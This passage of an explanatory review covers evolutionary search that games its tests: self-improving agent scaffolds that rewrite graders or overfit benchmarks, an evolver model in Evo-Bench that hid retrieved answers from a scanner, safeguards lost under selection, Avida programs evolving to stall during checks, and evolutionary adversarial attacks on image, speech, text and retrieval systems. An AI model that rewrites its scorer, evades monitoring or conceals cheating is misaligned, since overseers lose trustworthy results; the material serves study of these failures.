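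Harmony Harness did much better on held-out tasks, though its security gain also shrank, from 36.6 points to 20, when the crash types were new. One step in the system looks for benchmark-specific assumptions and either replaces them or stores them separately from the general code. Its developers ran the comparison themselves and chose the tasks used to test the other systems.

In another test, they removed the protections around the grader. The agent went straight to the file that computed the scores, and the run then reported 100 per cent on every measure. Those protections had been in place during the earlier perfect run, when the evaluator ran in an isolated container and the system restored the scoring files after every edit. Protecting the grader therefore stopped agents from rewriting it but not from fitting its tests.

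### Separating the writer from the scored agent

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that took the test also writes the next agent. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits these roles to measure how well different language models improve a scaffold. One model, the evolver, edits the scaffold, and a second model uses it to do the tasks. The second model is the same in every run of the main comparison.

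The evolver works through its own fixed scaffold. It can see the answers, scores and full records for 160 validation tasks, which it needs to work out what went wrong. It can write only to the scaffold it is improving and to a scratch folder. The scored agent gets a read-only copy of that scaffold, the public part of each task and an empty workspace, but not the answers or the evolver's notes. After at most 20 evaluations, the system freezes the scaffold and tests it on 448 held-out tasks.

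Huang and colleagues concentrated on three forms of cheating. An evolver may pass protected information to the scored agent, for instance by writing answers into the scaffold, or it may interfere with the scoring. The separation between the two agents is meant to prevent both. Third, an agent may search the web for the benchmark's answers. Many of the tasks require web access, so the researchers could not turn it off. Instead, they scanned retrieved text for known benchmark material and gave zero to any trial in which that material reached the agent.

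The third form is hiding retrieved answers from that scanner by paraphrasing or encoding them. The researchers checked for this by having an AI system audit the complete records of every run. It found such evasion with one of the nine evolvers, MiniMax M3. They set the affected trials to zero, and M3 still came fifth, with an overall score of 41.4.

They don't say how many trials this affected or how often the other two forms occurred. They ran each experiment only once, so finding cheating in one model out of nine is little evidence of how often any given model would cheat. Since the scored agent used the same model throughout the main comparison, the evasion presumably had something to do with M3's scaffold or its work as evolver, but they don't report which.

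Ordinary overfitting may have affected more runs than cheating did. Huang and colleagues give the final validation scores of three evolvers, which can be set beside their held-out scores:

| Evolver | Validation | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 45.9 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 45.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.6 | 39.1 |

All three scored 3.5 to 7.2 points lower on the held-out tasks than on the validation tasks. Chance explains some of this, since identical copies of one scaffold differed by up to 2.2 points on the validation tasks, and the held-out tasks may also be somewhat harder. All three still did far better on the held-out tasks than the starting scaffold, which scored 29.7. Evolution had therefore produced real improvements, along with any overfitting to the validation set.

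### Do all descendants inherit an exploit?

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that self-evolution makes temporary faults permanent. A static agent that goes wrong in one session returns to its original state in the next. An evolving agent may write the fault into its memory, tools or code, where its descendants inherit it. They also describe a "capability ratchet", by which a dangerous but useful tool stays in all later generations.

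The first step of this argument is sound, because these systems work by copying code to offspring. The hard-coded crash types show that scaffolds can carry such features and survive selection. Lin and colleagues also planted 40 attacks in an agent system called Hermes, and all 40 persisted. Those attacks, which a later section covers, were deliberate, so the result does not measure how an accidental exploit fares over many generations of competing scaffolds.

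"All later generations" is a stronger claim than these results support. A new edit can delete an exploit, just as the programs in EvoTrace kept losing lines of code and getting them back. Suppose carriers of an exploit have on average $1+a$ times as many offspring as other agents, and each offspring has a probability $q$ of losing it. While the exploit is rare, its share of the population grows if

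$$(1+a)(1-q) > 1.$$

An exploit that gives a 10 per cent advantage therefore spreads if fewer than about 9 per cent of offspring lose it. A large advantage can make an exploit very persistent, but if the designer fixes the evaluator, $a$ drops to zero or below and the exploit's share starts to fall. But the fix does not remove the exploit from existing scaffolds, and an archive that never discards anything will keep them.

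Some newer systems also let agents change the procedure that improves them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as examples. Lin and colleagues worry that any safeguard inside such a system becomes something else for it to optimise. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids part of this problem by preventing agents from changing its archive and selection rule.

### Does selection remove costly safeguards?

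Lin and colleagues also warn that evaluating variants purely on task performance may systematically discard safer ones, because safety can reduce performance, an effect known as the "safety tax". For example, a scaffold that does a security check before finishing each task might sometimes run out of time because of the check.

Selection can remove a safeguard that lowers an agent's score even slightly. Suppose half of a population has a safeguard that reduces scores by 5 per cent, and everything else is equal. Under roulette-wheel selection, the ratio of agents with the safeguard to agents without it shrinks by 5 per cent per generation, so about 26 per cent of the population still has it after 20 generations. If selection instead uses tournaments of two and scores are exact, the share falls to about 6 per cent in two rounds. In practice, a benchmark of 30 tasks would often fail to detect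 such a small difference. But a safeguard can disappear even if it does not affect the score, since selection does not remove agents whose edits delete it.

The experiments only weakly support this. When Yu and colleagues scored Meta-Harness on working code alone, security on held-out tasks fell in three of four comparisons across two benchmarks, a net loss of about 4 tasks out of 116. On the search tasks, security rose slightly on both benchmarks. The starting scaffold was also very simple, with tools to read files, write files and run commands, so it had few safeguards to remove. The small loss could equally have come from edits that made the agent worse at security in some other way.

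Safety and performance need not conflict either, since the safety tax applies only when a safeguard lowers the score. Yu and colleagues found that better scaffolds often improved both the code's correctness and its security. For instance, a scaffold that compiles its code and reads the errors may catch both ordinary bugs and dangerous ones.

Yu and colleagues do guard against one kind of removal. Each scaffold in their system includes tests of its own code, and every offspring must keep its parent's tests, because the easiest way to deal with a failing test is to delete it. They don't report how often this rule caught a deletion. A direct experiment would start with a scaffold that has a safeguard known to lower task performance by a certain amount, evolve many copies of it on task performance alone, and count how many lose the safeguard. Comparing them with a second group, whose version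 of the safeguard doesn't lower performance, would show how many of those losses are due to selection and how many to careless editing.

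## Can candidates evolve to hide from a test?

One descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a check by removing the markers the check looked for. A population can also evolve behaviour that stops during a test and resumes afterwards. The best-known example comes from Charles Ofria's work with Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete.

### Programs that played dead

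Avida's programs, which researchers call organisms, compete for memory and processor time. Those that copy themselves faster tend to leave more offspring, so selection needs no separate fitness function, as *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) explains. The usual set-up also rewards organisms for certain tasks. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) describes organisms that read binary numbers from their environment, do logic calculations on them and write out the results. An organism that performs such a task runs its code faster, and so copies itself faster.

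Ofria wanted to know how organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates. Gains in speed would have confused the result, because a lineage could succeed by being fast instead of robust. According to Lehman and colleagues, he therefore tried to block every mutation that increased speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment. The system deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent, and otherwise left it in the population.

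Replication rates held steady at first and then began to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they read those numbers, so they looked dead in the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

A program needs very little for this. Suppose its copying loop starts only if some calculation on the inputs gives a certain result. The loop may run on most numbers and happen not to run on the few in the test. (Lehman and colleagues don't describe the evolved code, so this is only one way it could have worked.)

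The check gave such organisms their advantage by removing their competitors. If one in 10,000 of the faster mutants happens to stall on the test's inputs, the system deletes the other 9,999, which would otherwise have competed with it. Its descendants inherit the stall, so any further gains in speed also pass the test. The stall can also evolve before the extra speed, because a mutation that stops copying only on the test's inputs passes the check and does no harm elsewhere.

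### Random inputs and repeated checks

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs, drawn from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because the organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has an even chance of surviving the test by not performing it. If it survives, it still performs the task at times in the normal environment, so it copies itself faster than organisms that never do. A program can use the inputs as its source of randomness, for instance by performing the task only when a number ends in 1.

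Testing each mutant several times would have made this harder. If an organism performs the task with probability $q$ in each check, and the system deletes it the first time it does so, its chance of passing $k$ independent checks is

$$(1-q)^k.$$

| How often it performs the task | 1 check | 3 checks | 10 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.003% |
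| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |

Ten checks catch nearly every organism that performs the task half the time, but they miss most of those that perform it 1 per cent of the time. Selection can therefore respond to extra checks by making the behaviour rarer. If the benefit of the task is proportional to $q$, the expected benefit that gets past the checks is $q(1-q)^k$, which is largest at

$$q = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

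With one check, the best rate is one half, and a quarter of the full benefit remains. With nine checks, the best rate is one in ten, and about 4 per cent remains. Adding more checks reduces the benefit further but never to zero, though at some point it becomes too small to matter compared with chance.

The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. An organism that stalls on one fixed set of inputs would pass a test that uses those inputs, even if the test were repeated a thousand times.

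Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked because he was measuring the behaviour he wanted to prevent in the population itself. An organism could still avoid elimination by copying itself no faster than its ancestors, but this gave it no advantage over them.

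This remedy suits cases where people can see the behaviour in use and stop it before it does lasting harm. For example, someone can easily delete a program that copies itself too fast. The remedy does not suit Feldt's aircraft brakes, because a fault that first appeared during a real landing could do lasting harm before anyone could stop it.

Like some other stories in the collection, Ofria's is a first-hand recollection without run counts or measured rates.

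### When does selection favour concealment?

Candidates can evolve to hide from a test only if it differs from normal use in some way that can affect what they do. In Avida, this difference was the fixed set of inputs. In a search for programs, it could be the size of the test problems, a time limit or the name of a folder. Offspring must also inherit the behaviour that depends on this difference, and passing the test must affect which candidates survive or reproduce.

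None of this requires intention. An Avida organism is a list of instructions drawn from a set of 26, and it has no awareness of Ofria. Saying that it "recognises" a test means only that its code runs differently on some inputs than on others.

A population keeps a behaviour that the test penalises only if the behaviour helps candidates reproduce in some other way. Ofria's organisms met this condition because speed still determined how many offspring they left. Candidates in an ordinary genetic algorithm usually don't, because their test scores alone determine how much they reproduce. They may fit the test too closely and then fail in use, but selection doesn't preserve any particular failure.

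The risk is greater when a designer adds a check against something that the main score rewards. A search that rewards fast programs and rejects wrong answers will favour programs that skip work the check doesn't test. Some of Sakana's GPU kernels apparently did this.

### Malaria parasites and rapid tests

Most rapid tests for falciparum malaria detect HRP2, a protein that is abundant in the blood of people infected with the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum*. Where health workers treat only patients who test positive, a parasite without the gene for HRP2 can escape the drugs and keep infecting mosquitoes. A similar protein, HRP3, sometimes triggers the same tests, so a parasite is hardest to detect when it lacks both genes.

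*Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (Feleke, Reichert and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 12,572 people with malaria symptoms at 108 health facilities near Ethiopia's borders. Each person took two rapid tests for HRP2, one of which also detected another parasite protein, LDH. Of the 2,714 people who tested positive for *P. falciparum*, 361 (13.3 per cent) were positive for LDH but negative for HRP2 on both tests. The researchers analysed DNA from 176 samples with this pattern and did not find the HRP2 gene in 128 (73 per cent). Multiplying the two percentages gives their estimate that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7 per cent of cases because the gene is missing. Regional estimates ranged from 1.1 per cent in Gambella to 14.9 per cent in Tigray.

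The problem may be much worse in some places. *Molecular, Transcriptomic, and Proteomic Characterization of Plasmodium Infections that Evade Detection* reports that a rapid test missed 26 of 29 infections among patients in the Ethiopian town of Mizan Aman. The parasites lacked both genes in 27 of the 29 infections, but the missed infections also had fewer parasites in the blood, which probably contributed to the test's failure.

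### Did testing drive the spread?

The best evidence of selection comes from the DNA next to the HRP2 gene. In the samples Feleke and colleagues sequenced, all the parasites without the gene had the same pattern of missing DNA, and their neighbouring DNA was nearly identical. Two of these parasites picked at random had about a 97 per cent chance of matching across the 28,000 DNA letters analysed. Reproduction shuffles parasite DNA and gradually breaks up long matches, so this one deletion must have spread recently and quickly. Around the HRP3 deletions, the chance of a match fell below 50 per cent within 1,000 letters, which suggests that those deletions are older or arose several times. This is strong evidence that selection recently favoured the HRP2 deletion, but it doesn't identify the cause.

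The timing is consistent with testing as the cause. Ethiopia introduced rapid tests in 2004, and their use worldwide grew rapidly after the World Health Organization adopted a test-and-treat policy in 2010. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* (Woldearegai, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) examined 74 samples from before that expansion. Two lacked both genes, and 21 lacked only the one for HRP3. The deletions existed before the tests were common, so testing could at most have helped them spread. It is hard to say how much they spread. With so few samples, the true share lacking both genes in 2009 could have been anywhere from under 1 to about 9 per cent, and most of the samples came from a different part of the country than the later survey.

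Mathematical models support the same explanation. In *Modelling the drivers of the spread of Plasmodium falciparum hrp2 gene deletions*, Watson, Slater and colleagues (2017) found that testing selects most strongly for the deletion where malaria is rare and many patients seek treatment. Where malaria is common, a patient is more likely to carry a second strain that makes the test positive, and many infected people are immune enough to feel well, so they never get tested.

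Using an updated model in *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*, Watson, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimate that parasites without the gene contribute 96.4 per cent as much to new infections each day as other parasites do. Without the benefit of escaping treatment, this small handicap would make them slowly decline. The model also correctly identifies the Horn of Africa as a high-risk region, but this is weak confirmation because the researchers estimated the handicap from surveys in two countries there, Eritrea and Ethiopia.

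*Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum* found that 31 of 50 infected patients at two hospitals in Eritrea had parasites without the HRP2 gene. Eritrea gave up the tests in 2016, and two years later the share was 9.4 per cent across three zones, according to *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes*. A fall is consistent with the handicap, but the share varies so much from place to place that the difference may mostly reflect where the researchers took their samples.

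Peru is the main difficulty for this explanation. Researchers first reported the deletions there in 2010, in an area where HRP2 tests were not in common use, so something other than testing can also make them common. Feleke and colleagues suggest that selection may favour the loss of neighbouring genes, or that the deletions may make the disease milder, so that fewer patients seek treatment. Testing probably drove the recent spread in the Horn of Africa, but it acted on deletions that already existed and may not have been the only cause.

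The parasites resemble Ofria's organisms in that the test eliminated those it detected and spared the rest. But the parasites have permanently lost the protein that the test measures, rather than behaving differently during a test, so a patient's second HRP2 test will probably miss them too.

Watson and colleagues (2025) recommend considering tests for both HRP2 and LDH, because a parasite would then have to lose both proteins at once to escape detection. The parasite also uses LDH, an enzyme, to get energy, so losing it would probably harm the parasite far more than losing HRP2. However, existing LDH tests are less sensitive than HRP2 tests, so parasites without HRP2 might keep a small advantage.

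HRP3 already serves as a second marker by accident, and it shows why checks should be independent. In the African surveys that Watson and colleagues collected, 41 per cent of the parasites without the HRP2 gene also lacked HRP3, compared with 5 per cent of those with it. The second marker was therefore missing more often in the parasites that doctors needed it to detect.

### Barnyard grass in rice fields

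Weeding rice by hand is also a test, and a weed can pass it by looking like rice. Barnyard grass (*Echinochloa crus-galli*) is a common weed of rice fields. One variety, *oryzicola*, is native to Asian rice fields and looks so much like young rice that weeders often leave it in the ground. Botanists compared the growth, development and variation of this mimic with cultivated rice and ordinary barnyard grass, and found that it was closer to the rice in many traits. They proposed that intensive hand weeding in Asia was the main cause of the resemblance.

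A small resemblance can be enough to start the process. Suppose a farmer pulls up 90 per cent of ordinary seedlings but only 80 per cent of those that look slightly like rice, and that all survivors produce the same number of seeds. The ratio of rice-like to ordinary weeds then doubles each season, so if one weed in 1,000 is rice-like at the start, about half are after ten seasons. If the farmer learns to pull 99 per cent of the ordinary seedlings but still only 80 per cent of the rice-like ones, the ratio grows twentyfold each season, and rice-like weeds are in the majority after three. More thorough weeding leaves fewer weeds but selects more strongly for mimicry. Seeds that lie dormant in the soil would slow the change in both cases.

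The grass is closer to Ofria's organisms than the parasites are, because its disguise is strongest when the test takes place. It looks most like rice as a seedling and becomes easier to distinguish after it has competed with the crop for weeks. But its appearance changes with age, not in response to the weeder, so a seedling in an unweeded field would look the same.

The botanists inferred the role of weeding from the resemblance, without watching it evolve. Rice and its mimic also grow in the same flooded fields, which could favour some of the same traits in both even without weeding. A direct test would be to grow mixed populations of the grass in flooded plots for many generations and hand-weed only half of the plots.

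## How does an attacker evolve inputs that score well and do harm?

Weeds evolved in response to hand weeding, and malaria parasites in response to testing, though nobody intended either practice as a breeding programme. An attacker can run such a process deliberately by using the target system's output as the fitness score, as in the image-classifier example in the first section.

In the earlier notation, suppose the score $F$ is a classifier's confidence that a picture shows a cat, and $V$ is how much the picture really looks like one. The attacker wants $F$ to rise entirely through the error, $E$, rather than through $V$ as an honest designer would hope. Selection on $F$ alone can't ensure this, because a real photograph of a cat would also score very well. Attackers therefore usually start from a picture of something else, such as a dog, and limit how much the candidates can differ from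 it.

In *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) describe three measures of an altered image's departure from the original: the number of changed pixels, the largest change to any single value, and the straight-line distance between the two images. They also argue that small changes matter less for security than much of the literature implies, because a machine doesn't distinguish a small change from a large one. Early attacks on spam filters, from 2004, could alter every character of an email. A small change helps mainly when a person will also look at the input.

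### Searching without gradients

An attacker with a copy of a classifier can calculate its gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel value on the classifier's confidence. Without a copy, the attacker has to estimate these effects by submitting altered images. ZOO, an attack from 2017, uses two queries for each estimate. A colour image for Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, has 299 × 299 × 3 values, so *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) puts a full gradient at 536,406 queries. ZOO avoids this by estimating only a few effects at each step, but then it needs a great many steps.

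A genetic algorithm does not need to estimate gradients, so it can also search inputs that have no useful gradient. For example, an attacker can't gradually change one word in a sentence into another, and a system that rounds or compresses images before classifying them may erase a tiny change.

### Fooling images

One of the best-known demonstrations began as an attempt to make recognisable pictures. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images using a neural network's confidence as the fitness score. They used LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection.

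They searched for all the classes at once with MAP-Elites, which AlphaEvolve also uses, keeping the best image found so far for each class in an archive. In each round, the algorithm picks a random image from the archive, mutates it and runs it through the network, which returns a confidence for every class. The new image replaces the stored image for any class in which it scores higher. A mutated copy of the best starfish image can therefore become the best baseball image without any extra queries.

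Nguyen and colleagues compared two encodings. The direct encoding stores separate numbers for each pixel, or 196,608 numbers for a 256 × 256 colour image. The numbers start out random. Each has a 10 per cent chance of mutating at first, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations.

The other encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Running it for every pixel produces the whole picture. Applying a sine function to one of the coordinates makes the picture repeat in that direction, and applying a bell-shaped function makes it symmetrical. One mutation can therefore change the entire picture in an orderly way. Users of the website Picbreeder had already bred recognisable objects with this encoding by repeatedly picking the images they liked, so Nguyen and colleagues knew it could produce them.

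An attacker can use a network's confidence as the fitness score and evolve images that score well without resembling the class the network assigns. In experiments on digits, the direct and CPPN encodings both reached a median confidence of 99.99 per cent within 200 generations, with images that looked nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, though it produced images for 45 classes that looked like static but scored at least 99 per cent. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, about the same as real photographs get.

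Part of the reason lies in how such a network calculates confidence. It gives each class $c$ a raw score $z_c$ and converts the raw scores with the formula

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The classifier's confidence depends only on the differences between the raw scores. If the other 999 classes have equal scores, a lead of about 16 is enough for 99.99 per cent confidence in "lion". A picture can reach that without looking much like a lion, as long as it looks even less like any of the other classes.

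Nguyen and colleagues give a similar explanation. The network learns boundaries between classes, and real photographs can occupy only a small part of the region on one side of a boundary. They suggest that a model that also estimated how likely an image is to occur could discount unlikely ones. They couldn't test this because such models did not yet work well on datasets as large as ImageNet.

The evolved images had some features of the objects the network classified them as. The starfish image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the baseball image had red stitching on white. Many CPPN images repeated one motif, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The network apparently responded to parts of an object regardless of how they were arranged.

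Dogs and cats, which take up well over 100 of the 1,000 classes, were harder to fake. If two breeds have the same raw score, the network's confidence in either can't exceed 50 per cent, so a pattern that raises the raw scores of several breeds gets low confidence for each. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the network had learned dogs and cats better because it had more examples of them.

Some images fooled networks that had played no part in their evolution. When the researchers trained two ImageNet networks of the same design from different random starting points, the two agreed on the label of 64 per cent of the images evolved on one of them, but both were at least 99 per cent confident about only 6 per cent of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, agreed on roughly one image in five. An attacker who can't query the target network freely could therefore evolve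 images on a private network and submit the highest-scoring ones, but most of them would fail.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding evolved images to the training data under a new label, "fooling images", then training a new network and running evolution against it. This didn't help with digits, even after 15 rounds, when the new class made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, but only because they gave the new class about seven times as many images as an ordinary one.

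The retrained network had partly learned to spot the encoding. It put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the new class too, although it had never seen images like them. An attacker who switched to another encoding might therefore get past it. (Whether retraining can keep up with an attacker who also adapts is a question for the section on evolving tests.)

### The one-pixel attack

Three years later, Su, Vargas and Sakurai asked how little of a real photograph an attacker needs to change (*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). Each candidate is five numbers: a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. They worked mostly with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. With 256 levels per colour, there are about 17 billion possible candidates for each photograph.

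The search uses differential evolution, which the first section described, with $F = 0.5$ and without the mixing step. The population has 400 candidates, and the search stops after 100 generations at the latest. (The published formula adds the last two terms where differential evolution subtracts one from the other. That is presumably a misprint, since Su and colleagues call it the usual formula.)

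The fitness score on CIFAR-10 is simply the network's confidence in the wrong label that the attacker wants,

$$f_{\text{target}}(x + e),$$

where $x$ is the original image and $e$ is the change to one pixel. On ImageNet, where the attacker accepts any wrong label, the search lowers the confidence in the right one instead. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that ended up with any wrong label:

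| Network | Altered images, evolution | Altered images, random search | Original images, evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.7 | 49.7 | 22.6 |
| Network in Network | 72.9 | 41.7 | 35.2 |
| VGG16 | 63.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 |

The higher figures, which appear in the paper's abstract, overstate how well the attack works. They come from an altered version of CIFAR-10 with rotated, blurred and damaged images, and they include images that the networks had misclassified before the attack. The last column includes only images that the networks had classified correctly, and its rates are less than half as high. The two sets of rates aren't perfectly comparable, because Su and colleagues also changed two of the networks slightly and used a smaller search in at least part of that test. A follow-up, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), also counts only attacks on correctly classified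 images.

On ImageNet, the attack worked on 16 per cent of images against a version of AlexNet, and the model's confidence in the wrong labels averaged 23 per cent. The model correctly classified only 57 per cent of ordinary images.

The attack also needed many evaluations for such a small change, averaging 12,400 to 25,600 per adversarial image, depending on the network. The change to the pixel itself could be large, with its colour values moving by 123 to 158 levels out of 255 on average. Attackers succeed much more often when they can change more pixels. With three pixels, the success rate on the all-convolutional network rose from 68.7 to 86.5 per cent, and Su and colleagues cite an older search method that reached 98 per cent on original CIFAR-10 images by changing about 30.

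A low success rate for the one-pixel attack doesn't mean a network is safe in general. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* notes that a network may resist this attack but be vulnerable to the usual ones, which change many pixels slightly, or the reverse.

### GenAttack

GenAttack, published in 2018, is closer to the genetic algorithm of the first section. Each candidate adds noise to the whole image, but no value may change by more than a fixed limit. For colour photographs, the limit is 5 per cent of the full range, or about 13 levels out of 255. The population has only six members, because every candidate requires a query. Crossover takes each value from one parent or the other, and the algorithm also uses mutation and elitism.

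With $f_j(x)$ as the classifier's confidence in class $j$ and $t$ as the label the attacker wants, the fitness score is

$$\log f_t(x) - \log \sum_{j \neq t} f_j(x).$$

The confidences add up to one, so the score is the logarithm of the odds on the target label. A rise in confidence from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent adds about 0.69 to the score, as does a rise from 50 to 67 per cent. This helps at the start, when the target label has almost no confidence and any gains in confidence are tiny.

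(One published detail looks wrong. The share of values that a parent contributes is its fitness divided by the sum of both parents' fitnesses. As long as both are negative, that favours the worse parent: with scores of −3 and −6, the better one contributes a third. The software presumably does something else.)

Alzantot and colleagues picked a random target label for each image and compared their attack with ZOO:

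| Victim | GenAttack success | Median queries | ZOO success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |
| ImageNet, trained to resist attacks | 95% | 21,966 | 6% | 3,584,623 |

The medians cover successful attacks only, and the ImageNet rows come from 100 images. The defence in the last row adds adversarial examples from other networks to the training data. It roughly doubled the number of queries but stopped few attacks.

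GenAttack also got past defences that interfere with gradients. One rounds colour values to fewer levels, and another compresses the image as a JPEG file before classifying it. Both can wipe out the tiny test changes that a gradient estimate depends on. On ImageNet, GenAttack succeeded 95 per cent of the time against rounding and 89 per cent against JPEG compression, compared with 8 and 0 per cent for ZOO. The 89 per cent is less impressive because the JPEG test allowed GenAttack changes three times as large as usual.

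A third defence deletes half of the pixels at random and reconstructs the image, so the same image gets a different score each time. This is the noisy evaluation described in the second section, and Alzantot and colleagues dealt with it by averaging 32 queries per candidate. The attack then worked on 70 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, again with the larger limit, using a median of about 188,000 queries. Without retraining, the defence also cut the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 80 to 40 per cent.

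### When the victim returns only a label

These results are now old. Both attacks depend on the model's confidence scores, which its owner can withhold by returning only a label. Suppose a mutation raises the model's confidence that a dog picture shows a cat from 2 to 4 per cent. The label is still "dog", so the mutated picture scores the same as every other candidate and selection cannot favour it.

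Attackers avoid this problem by starting with an image that already has the wrong label, such as a real photograph of a cat, and evolving it towards the dog picture while the label stays "cat". The fitness score is now the distance to the dog picture, which the attacker can calculate without querying the victim model. The attacker uses the model's label only to check whether a candidate is valid.

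Hiding a classifier's confidence scores once gave some protection. Alzantot and colleagues estimated that Boundary Attack, an early method that sees only the predicted label, needed about 72 times as many queries as GenAttack, which uses the scores, on an undefended ImageNet classifier.

*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) introduces SparseEvo, an attack that searches for the fewest pixel changes that make a network mislabel an image. Each candidate is a string of bits, one per pixel. A one keeps the pixel from the wrongly labelled starting image, and a zero restores the original pixel. The attacker wants as few ones as possible, the reverse of OneMax, while keeping the label wrong. That condition makes the problem hard. Even a 32 × 32 image has $2^{1024}$ possible strings, and no known method finds the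 best one quickly in every case. Vo and colleagues report that, with a limited number of queries, SparseEvo competes with leading gradient-based attacks that have full access to the network.

Tajima and Ono (2024), in *EvolBA* (also spelled EvoIBA in later papers), address a different weakness in earlier label-only attacks, which search only near their current position and get stuck there. Their attack minimises the straight-line distance to the original and occasionally jumps to a new region. It uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns from successful candidates which changes tend to work together. CMA-ES was already popular for attacks that use confidence scores, according to Duwe (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*.

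Newer work has overtaken SparseEvo. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best number of pixels to restore at once changes during an attack. Suppose 100 pixels differ from the original and ten of them are essential to the wrong label. Restoring four random pixels at a time then removes an average of 2.6 changes per query, compared with 0.9 for one at a time. When only 20 changed pixels remain, including the ten essential ones, restoring four at a time removes an average of 0.17 changes per query, compared with 0.5 for one at a time, because most groups of four now contain an essential pixel and the attacker has to undo the restoration.

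Zhou and colleagues use reinforcement learning to choose the group size and the order of the tests as the attack proceeds. On CIFAR-10, their attack produced a chosen wrong label for 61 per cent of images while changing at most 1 per cent of each image's values, or about ten pixels. SparseEvo succeeded on 25 per cent under the same conditions. The learning seems to matter, because the attack performed much worse when the researchers withheld or scrambled the information about its progress.

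On ImageNet, with changes to at most one value in 200, the new attack succeeded on 75.5 per cent of images against ResNet-50 and almost as many, 73 per cent, against a vision transformer, a newer kind of network. But ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and the vision transformer from 2020, and both are research classifiers that answer as many queries as the experiment allows. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed against a commercial system of 2026, which may limit queries or look for suspicious series of similar images.

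A wrong label does not necessarily do harm. Nguyen and colleagues imagined attackers deceiving a face-recognition camera or a driverless car, but their experiments fed image files directly into a network. Serban and colleagues note that other researchers consider some of the field's security claims exaggerated and want such claims to state clearly what the attacker can do and gain.

### Speech, text and other targets

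The same approach works on other kinds of input if the attacker can vary them and keep them acceptable. An altered speech recording, for example, has to sound nearly unchanged to a listener. Dong and colleagues describe a 2019 attack that evolves recordings toward two objectives at once, errors in the transcript and similarity to the original sound. Akagaki, Tajima and Ono (2026) have since proposed an evolutionary attack on speech recognition that doesn't use confidence scores.

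The difficulty with text is preserving its meaning. Some of GenAttack's developers also evolved sentences by replacing words, and a language classifier got the new sentences wrong even though they were similar in meaning to the originals.

An attacker can also alter the documents that a retrieval system looks up and passes to a language model. An attack called GARAG evolved small changes to these documents that made the system's answers worse, without changing the user's question.

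Researchers have also used evolutionary search to attack malware scanners that rely on machine learning and to find inputs that get past the safeguards of language models.

### Is evolution the best tool?

An attacker with a copy of the network has little reason to use evolution. In GenAttack's tests, a standard gradient-based attack with full access succeeded on every image. Nguyen and colleagues also used the gradient to produce fooling images that the network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence.

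Without that access, the answer is less clear. ZOO needed 237 times as many queries as GenAttack, but while Alzantot and colleagues were writing, two other teams found better ways to estimate gradients. Their methods needed 13,099 and 14,737 queries on Inception-v3, compared with GenAttack's 11,081, so GenAttack used only 15 to 25 per cent fewer.

Even that lead may not come from evolution, because the figure of 11,081 queries depends on two additions to the genetic algorithm. One evolves the noise on a coarse grid and enlarges it to fit the image, which leaves far fewer numbers to search. The other reduces mutation whenever progress stalls. Without them, the genetic algorithm needed 97,493 queries, about seven times as many as either rival. The coarse grid was inspired by one of the rival papers and is not specific to evolution.

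*A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (2020) makes the related criticism that standard evolutionary algorithms cope badly with very large numbers of variables. It argues that the one-pixel attack avoided this problem only by changing a single pixel, and that GenAttack ignored it. The criticism of GenAttack is unfair, since its coarse grid was meant to address this problem, but the 97,493 queries support the general point.

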